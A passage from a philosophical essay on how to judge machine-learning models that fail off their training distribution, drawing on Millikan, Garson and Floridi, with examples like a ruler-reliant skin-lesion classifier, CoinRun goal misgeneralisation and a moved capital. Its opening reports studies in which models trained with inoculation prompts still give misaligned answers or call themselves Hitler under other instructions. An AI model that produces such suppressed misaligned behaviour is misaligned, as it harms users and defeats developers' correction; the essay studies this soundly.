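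On the training-history view, the instruction could be a Normal condition for the bad behaviour, since it was present whenever that behaviour succeeded. We might expect the behaviour to return only under a similar instruction. But Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could also bring out misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that could lead them to answer as Hitler, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In tests with a format from the training data, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time they were given the original instruction. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, even though their training runs differed only in the random seed.

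The wording may play the same role as the ruler at the clinic. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the instruction used an invented word, but models often still misbehaved when the instruction was negated. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that brought suppressed behaviour back most strongly also produced internal activity closer to that of the training instruction. This similarity helps predict when the behaviour will return, but it doesn't show whether the model is supposed to obey an instruction's meaning or react to its wording.

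### Leaving out the number four

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. For instance, anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They thought neural networks didn't explain this. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed to have met the challenge with a network that learned to interpret made-up languages from a few examples. If "fep" meant a red disc and "blicket" meant repeating a disc three times, the network should work out that "fep blicket" meant three red discs.

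In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested that network on 100 new strings in a grammar that Lake and Baroni had used. They also swapped the colours that the words stood for, which should have made no difference. The network got 51 of the strings right with every pairing of words and colours, 24 with only some, and 25 with none.

In training, every rule produced between two and eight discs. The network couldn't learn from examples to repeat a disc nine times, or even to leave it as a single disc. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new models, changing how often rules of each length occurred but keeping the same type of network and training method. When they left out rules of length four, the model couldn't reliably apply a rule repeating a disc four times, although it had been trained on rules of lengths three and five. When they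 made every length from two to eight equally common, the model struggled to generalise at all. They expect people would have no trouble filling in the missing four, but they didn't test this.

This matters for Millikan's argument about new cases, which needs a general explanation of past success. If the model had succeeded by counting and repeating, leaving out four should have made little difference. Its failure suggests that its successes had a narrower explanation, in which case its history may not set a standard for four. But the failure doesn't prove this, because the model could have a general method that something blocks at four, just as Millikan's male hoverflies could have the purpose of turning at speeds they were blind to. To decide between these explanations, we would have to look at how the model produced its correct answers.

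Perfect behaviour wouldn't settle the matter either. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has only four sentences, which they could store as a list. Such minds would never make a mistake, but the list wouldn't explain why they all had exactly those four sentences.

### Results that would embarrass each view

A CoinRun agent that had only seen coins in the rightmost fifth of a level found them anywhere, presumably by the method it had used in training. If the Normal conditions were the whole training distribution, a coin in the left half would be abnormal for this agent. It would be odd to treat its success there as a fluke, like wind carrying bees to nectar, so the result is awkward for this view.

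A disposition that training produced but that never helped the model succeed would be a problem for defenders of training history. Li and colleagues found something close to this. On the unfamiliar strings, a few networks answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. This shortcut would be right only 75% of the time on familiar strings, so the networks can't have been relying on it there. The researchers suspect that it was left over from early in training, when it may have been useful, and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. If so, defenders can explain where the shortcut came from, but they must still decide whether that early success gives it a function now.

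On the intended-deployment view, a model can fail to do what its designers meant it to do, so its behaviour isn't evidence against the view. Evidence about what the designers intended could be. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, says that the goal is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". This mentions both the coin and the end of the level, so it is almost as ambiguous as the training. Langosco and colleagues say that the intended objective was the coin. But they also trained their agents to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, and an agent that ran past the coin served that purpose well.

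Incoherent behaviour would be a problem for the view that a model's purpose comes from its present organisation, or from the interpretation that best fits its behaviour. The preferences that Brown and Young measured were coherent enough to support such an interpretation. The CoinRun agent is harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether its goal was to reach the end wall or to keep moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the critic gave the highest value to being beside it, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there. Some of the language models in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) kept switching between rules on unfamiliar sentences while their accuracy on familiar ones stayed steady. An interpretation based on the unfamiliar sentences would have to change just as often.

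These experiments provide little evidence for or against the view that later use gives a model its purpose, because people didn't go on to use the models for anything else. Suppose people kept copying a CoinRun agent because they enjoyed watching it run to the right. If we still thought it had failed whenever it missed a coin, that would count against this view, though the evidence would be about our judgements rather than the agent.

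If ascribing purposes to models helped us predict their behaviour better, that would count against the view that models have none. So far, researchers have made predictions without ascribing purposes. Li and colleagues used patterns of attention on familiar strings to predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar ones. Brown and Young predicted agents' preferences by simulating how a few variables would change in training, and their method also worked for kinds of training they hadn't used to develop it. Their simulation relies on what earned rewards in training, which suggests that training history is useful for prediction even if it doesn't give a model a purpose.

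## What kind of failure an off-distribution failure is

A doctor who knows only that a patient is limping doesn't yet know what to treat. Similarly, a model may do badly on unfamiliar inputs for several reasons, and the same wrong answer could fit any of these diagnoses:

1. The model is defective, so something about the model itself prevents it from doing what it is for.
2. The model is sound, but its Normal conditions are absent.
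3. The model acquired a purpose other than the one its designers intended.
4. The model hasn't failed by its own standard, either because it did what it is for or because it isn't for anything.

The last two often go together, but not always. A CoinRun agent whose purpose is to reach the end of the level succeeds by its own standard when it runs past the coin. If an enemy kills it halfway, it fails even at that purpose, which its designers never intended. A model can also disappoint people while doing what its designers intended. A weather model may give a 10% chance of rain on a day when it rains, but the forecast was fine if it rains on one in ten of the days given that chance.

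### Defects and mismatches

A blindfolded person can't see, but there is nothing wrong with her eyes. Garson uses this case in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View* to show that a thing can be unable to perform its function without being dysfunctional. It is dysfunctional only if the cause is in the thing itself and not in an unsuitable environment.

Garson's main example is *Daphnia*, a crustacean about 3 millimetres long. If a young *Daphnia* detects a chemical that predators release, it grows a hard, helmet-shaped head that makes it difficult to swallow. The helmet slows the animal down, takes extra food to maintain and is more or less permanent. If we hatch some *Daphnia* among predators and then remove the predators, the animals do badly because their helmets still burden them but no longer help. Garson argues that nothing has gone wrong inside them. A deployed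 model is in a similar position if it was trained in one environment and its weights stay fixed in another.

A mismatch can be as serious as a dysfunction. Garson uses *Daphnia* to argue that some anxiety disorders might be mismatches between a person's early and adult surroundings, and that they would still be genuine disorders.

We can often tell a defect from a mismatch by returning something to the conditions in which it used to work. A healthy eye sees again when the blindfold comes off, and the skin-lesion classifier would score 98% again at the clinic. If a faulty download had scrambled the classifier's weights, it would do badly at the clinic too. But this test works only if the clinic provides the classifier's Normal conditions. If phone photographs are its Normal conditions instead, then it missed the 200 malignancies under Normal conditions and is defective.

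The diagnosis also depends on how we describe the function. A heart circulates blood by beating, and brings nutrients to cells by circulating blood. Suppose someone's heart beats normally but a ruptured artery in the brain stops the blood from circulating properly. Garson, following Neander, says that a thing is dysfunctional only if it can't perform its most immediate function, which for the heart is beating. One practical reason is that calling something dysfunctional suggests a doctor should treat it, and here the doctor should treat the artery.

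Goslings normally follow the first large thing they see moving in the right way, which is usually their mother. Jerome Wakefield, whose theory of mental disorder Garson criticises, discusses a gosling that becomes attached to a passing porcupine instead, and calls this a dysfunction. Garson replies that the gosling's mechanism did its immediate job, and would have been dysfunctional if it had ignored a porcupine that moved in the right way.

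Gradient descent did something similar at the clinic. Its immediate job was to lower the loss on the photographs it received, and it would have done this worse if it had ignored the rulers. The classifier's immediate job was arguably to respond to rulers, and it correctly found none in the phone photographs. If we extend Garson's test from organisms to programs, neither the training program nor the classifier is dysfunctional.

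Millikan's account of derived functions allows the classifier's function to come from the engineers instead. In that case, the classifier can still be defective, because the skewed photographs were an abnormal condition for the program that trained it.

The most immediate description is also risky to use for programs, because we can nearly always describe what a program does in a way that makes it a perfect success. If its function were to carry out its own instructions, for instance, it could hardly ever fail.

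### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero reach a similar conclusion in *On malfunctioning software* (2014). They say that an object dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective than we can justifiably expect for things of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is dysfunctional because it fails more often than others of its type. But every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so no copy can be less reliable than the others unless the hardware is at fault. They conclude that a copy of a program can't dysfunction.

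Floridi and colleagues give the example of a programmer who means to write a program that calculates *x* × *y* but writes one that calculates *x* + *y*. If the inputs are 2 and 2, the output is 4 either way, but if they are 3 and 4, the output is 7 when the programmer wanted 12. They say we should judge copies of this program as adding programs, so the copies work correctly and the mistake was the programmer's.

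They use the word "misfunction" for a different problem, in which something does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. Their examples include an oven that cooks well but scorches the floor. They allow that a type of software can misfunction in a loose sense, if comparable software does the same job without the side effect. The term doesn't fit the classifier, because missing a malignancy isn't a side effect of recognising malignancies. It would better describe a chatbot that answered questions well but revealed other people's messages.

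Every copy of the classifier would miss the same 200 lesions, so reinstalling it wouldn't help. No copy is dysfunctional by Floridi and colleagues' definition if we compare it only with other copies. But they say that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, we could call that model dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. We could similarly compare the ruler detector with the imagined program that examines the lesions themselves and is right 90% of the time on phones. The ruler detector is less reliable there, so it is dysfunctional compared with skin-lesion classifiers in general.

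They think their argument shows that Millikan was wrong to say that anything with a function can be defective. She could reply that a fault is still a fault when every copy has it, as with the hoverflies that all share a blind spot.

The adding program also differs from the classifier in that its mistake is in its code, where the programmer can find it. No line of the classifier's code mentions rulers. The training code did what the engineers wrote it to do, and the labels were mostly right, so the engineers' mistake was to rely on those photographs.

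De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, dispute the idea that every software failure comes from either hardware or design. They say it assumes that software is a self-contained unit through which an engineer completely controls a machine. But software is too complex for engineers to find every fault, and many people and processes help to create and run it, so its performance can vary without a hardware failure or a design error. This seems especially plausible for trained models, because engineers choose the examples and the loss but not the weights. For instance, an update to a phone's camera might sharpen its photographs so much that the classifier mistakes skin creases for ruler marks.

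### Two hundred missed malignancies

A diagnosis is useful partly because it suggests a repair. *Artifacts and intervention* (2023) argues that ascribing a function to an artefact has implications for how users have reason to intervene when it has undesired effects. The table applies each position to the classifier, which answered "benign" every time on people's phones.

| What supplies the standard | Purpose | Normal conditions | Verdict on the 200 misses | Repair implied |
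|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training history, going by what explained the benefit | To match the clinic's labels, or to recognise malignancy | Rulers usually lie beside malignant lesions and seldom beside benign ones | Sound, but a Normal condition is absent | Restore the condition, or retrain without it |
| Training history, going by what the model responds to | To detect rulers, on one reading | Rulers look like the clinic's and are visible | No failure by its own standard, but an unintended purpose | Train it for a different purpose |
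| The whole training distribution | To keep the loss low on photographs like the clinic's | The clinic's mix of photographs | Sound, but outside its conditions | Use it only on such photographs, or train it on others |
| Intended deployment | To recognise malignant lesions in photographs from phones | A working camera, decent light and human skin | Defective | Change the model |
| Recent use | None at release, but later perhaps to find rulers for archivists | Whatever explains its recent success | No failure by its own standard | Find a use that suits it, or withdraw it |
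| Users' goals | To help people decide whether to see a doctor, if any copies do so | "Appropriate" conditions, which are hard to specify | Defective if other copies help people, and otherwise no failure | Make it useful to them |
| A chosen interpretation | The task the researcher chooses | The inputs the researcher includes | 200 errors about malignancy, or none about rulers | Change the model, or change the words on the screen |
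| Nothing | None | None | No failure by the program, though 200 answers were false | Whatever would help the patients |

In most rows, retraining the classifier on phone photographs would be reasonable, so engineers may not need to agree on a diagnosis before they start. But some of the other repairs look much worse.

If the classifier is sound and only lacks a Normal condition, we might try asking people to put rulers in their photographs. If they put one beside every lesion, the classifier would label all 1,000 lesions malignant. It would catch the 200 malignancies but give 800 false alarms, and its accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%. If people used a ruler only for lesions that worried them, the classifier's labels would just match their own suspicions.

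To restore the Normal condition, we would have to bring back the clinic's staff to decide where the rulers go, and they could then do the job without the classifier. So it may be better to repair the model, even if it was the environment that changed.

Changing the words on the screen to "ruler" and "no ruler" would make all 1,000 answers correct and so meet the standard we chose, but it wouldn't help the people who complained, or anyone else, decide whether to see a doctor.

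Even if the mismatch diagnosis is correct, the company is still responsible for putting the classifier in an environment that didn't suit it. The company might say that its program works well and that people used it in the wrong place. Floridi and colleagues accept a similar excuse for a missile designed to hit slow aircraft, which isn't malfunctioning if it can't hit a modern jet. But the company itself released the classifier for phones.

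### When a capital moves

A model can also become wrong when a fact changes but its input stays the same. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a short while, few people hear the news, and most go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model with no further training still answers "Warsaw".

Williams says that this answer still succeeds if the model has had only pre-training, because the model's task is to produce probable continuations and "Warsaw" is still the most probable one. But if human feedback gave the model the task of answering truthfully, the same answer fails. This difference can hold even if the two models use much the same internal process, because training stabilised their answers for different reasons.

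The pre-trained model may begin to fail when the news spreads. Suppose it gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 and "Kraków" 0.05. Its average loss is about 0.2 while people write "Warsaw" 95% of the time and "Kraków" the rest, but rises to about 2.7 when they write "Warsaw" only 10% of the time. The higher loss is a failure if the model's task is to predict what people write now. But the model learned from text written before the move, and its task could be to continue text of that kind. "Warsaw" would then still be the right prediction.

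We can partly reconcile these by saying that the model's job is to continue whatever passage it receives. It should still continue a passage from an old newspaper with "Warsaw", but it should continue one printed after the move became widely known with "Kraków", even though its training didn't prepare it for the later one.

The truthful model's failure looks like a mismatch. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that suggests how such a model might work. A language model answered questions about capitals partly by adding a list of numbers to its internal activity, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while the model was processing other countries, the model often became more likely to name the right capital, such as Beijing for China, though in 37% of cases the list had no effect. If Poland's capital moved,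 a mechanism like this could keep working exactly as before, and by Garson's test it wouldn't be dysfunctional, because the change was in Poland.

The model's relational function would still be to name the capital, whichever city that is. It would now be supposed to answer "Kraków", just as the chameleon on the pink towel is supposed to turn pink, though neither has the conditions it needs to succeed.

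Human feedback doesn't guarantee this verdict, though. If it stabilised answers that raters approve of, true or not, then "Warsaw" would count as a success until people like the raters heard that the capital had moved. On the intended-deployment view, the verdict depends on what the developers planned. If they told users that the model knew nothing after a certain date, a question about today's capital might fall outside the plan, as the modern jet did for the missile.

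A defective model could even do better than a sound one. Suppose that damage to a truthful model's weights makes it answer "Kraków" to every question about a capital. After Poland's capital moves to Kraków, the damaged model is right about Poland, but only by luck, like the bees that the wind carries to nectar. An undamaged copy still answers "Warsaw" and is wrong. If we tested both only on Poland, we would conclude that the undamaged model was the defective one.

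### Three kinds of unfulfilled purpose

The models in these examples have at least succeeded in training, or are copies of models that did. Whether a model could have a purpose it never fulfils depends on where the successes are missing.

A model may have fulfilled its purpose in training but never in use. Suppose a bank trains a model to detect fraud, and the model does well in training, but the bank closes before anyone uses it. On the training-history view, the model has a purpose because its earlier successes shaped its weights. On the intended-deployment view, it has a purpose because the bank meant it to detect fraud. A theory based only on recent use would have to count training as use or imply that the model never acquired a purpose. Cummins's theory requires only that the model be able to detect fraud, so the model can have that function even if nobody uses it.

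In other cases the model has never fulfilled its purpose, but its predecessors have. Damage during downloading might stop a copy of the fraud detector from ever giving a sensible answer. Under Millikan's first condition the copy could still be for detecting fraud, because it was copied from a model that detected fraud. Under Cummins's theory it couldn't be, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a thing can't have a causal-role function that it isn't disposed to perform.

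The question is harder when the new model isn't a copy. Suppose a hospital trains a new classifier from scratch every year with the same code. One year somebody accidentally shuffles the labels, and the classifier learns nothing about lesions. If functions come only from a model's own learning, this classifier doesn't have the function of recognising lesions, because it never recognised them. But the hospital kept using the code because it had produced good classifiers before. On Millikan's theory, the code could therefore give this year's classifier that function, even though it never learned to perform it. So two theories that both appeal to history can disagree about whether this classifier has failed.

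A thing can also have a purpose that nothing has ever fulfilled. Millikan recalls a train brake that Christopher Robin, the boy in A. A. Milne's children's books, made with string. He says it is a very good brake but hasn't worked yet. She thinks the joke is that he calls it very good, not that he calls it a brake. Her theory can count it as a brake because it gets its function from his intention.

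The skin-lesion classifier could be an example of the first or third kind, depending on how narrowly we describe its purpose. If its purpose is to recognise malignant lesions, it did so 1,900 times at the clinic. But if its purpose is to recognise them in phone photographs, neither it nor any earlier model of its kind has done so.

### Purposes that nothing could fulfil

Christopher Robin might still get his brake to work, but some artefacts can't do what they are apparently for. The philosopher Beth Preston calls their functions "phantom functions". Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet for protection against the evil eye. If the evil eye doesn't exist, no nazar has ever protected anybody from it. Artiga also mentions a man who claimed in 2013 to have invented a time machine. Newspapers doubted that it worked, but they generally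 didn't doubt that it was for time travel.

Such cases are a problem for the theory that an artefact's function is the effect that explains why people reproduced earlier artefacts of its type. Parsons (2019), in *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function*, discusses Preston's example of feng shui mirrors, which are for deflecting qi energy. No mirror has ever done this, so deflecting qi can't be the effect that explains why people make more of them. Preston concludes that the theory is wrong, while Parsons argues that it can account for these cases.

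The mirrors can reassure their owners, and that may be why people keep buying them, so one possible defence is that reassurance is what they are really for. But then a mirror that reassures its owner would be a complete success, and the owner would be wrong about what her mirror is for.

Artiga combines history with intention instead. In a paradigm case of an artefact's function, people have reproduced the artefact partly because earlier ones had some effect, and someone with control over it intends it to have that effect. People intend a nazar to protect them from the evil eye, but they haven't reproduced nazars even partly because earlier ones did so, so this isn't a paradigm case of a function.

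A trained model could have a phantom function too. Suppose somebody trains a network on the past results of a fair lottery to predict the next draw. The network may memorise the old results and reach a very low loss, but each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so no model could predict the next one better than chance. If the network's purpose comes from its training, that purpose may be to reproduce the old results, which it does very well, but if it comes from the maker's intention, the purpose is to predict the next draw, and the network fails. Houkes and Vermaas would presumably deny that predicting the next draw is its function, because nobody could justify the belief that it can do this.

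If we accept the maker's purpose, Normal conditions for it are hard to find, because there are no past successes to explain. The maker may have assumed that old draws influence new ones, but this has never been true of a fair lottery, so it isn't a condition that the model has lost. Calling the model "defective" doesn't seem quite right either, because a better-made model wouldn't do any better. The fault seems to lie in the maker's plan. So an intention might give a model a purpose even when the model could not fulfil it under any circumstances.

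Bug zappers, another of Preston's examples, are less clear. People buy them to reduce the number of mosquitoes, but Artiga says there is some evidence that they aren't very efficient at this and might even increase the number. They do kill insects, so they can perform an immediate function while failing at the one their buyers care about. The skin-lesion classifier could be similarly harmful. If some of the 200 people with malignancies would otherwise have seen a doctor, they might stay at home because of its answer.

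### When the conditions never return

Penguins' flippers aren't for flying, although selection once favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain why some philosophers look to recent selection to determine a trait's function. Penguins' wings lost the function of flight because selection stopped favouring them for flying, and they changed. The example doesn't show that a purpose lapses when its Normal conditions disappear, since the air needed for flight is still there.

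*Daphnia* in a lake that has permanently lost its predators would be a better example of missing conditions. The animals that already have helmets won't need them again, but the helmets are still for protection. If later generations keep the ability to grow helmets without ever using it, recent selection won't explain why they have it, and the ability may have lost its function under a theory that bases function only on recent selection.

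Penguins lost the function of flight over many generations, not within any one bird's life. A released model with fixed weights is more like one bird than a lineage, so the penguin case gives little reason to think that the model loses its purpose when its normal conditions disappear. If a bank trains a model to read a certain paper form and then stops using the form, the model still seems to be for reading that form, just as a key can be for a lock that no longer exists.

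If the bank keeps retraining the model on new forms, later versions' ability to read the old one may fade, or may survive because nothing in the new training disturbs it. On the recent-selection view, an ability that survives only in this way has no function. It still has none if we add Schwartz's requirement of continued usefulness, because nobody has any old forms to read. On the intended-deployment view, the function may end as soon as the designers leave the old form out of their plans, even if the model can still read it perfectly.

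If a model's purpose comes from helping its users, the model could lose that purpose and later regain it. It would lose it when the bank ran out of old forms, and regain it if someone found a box of them in the basement and the model could still read them. If purpose comes from training history instead, the original model was for reading those forms the whole time.
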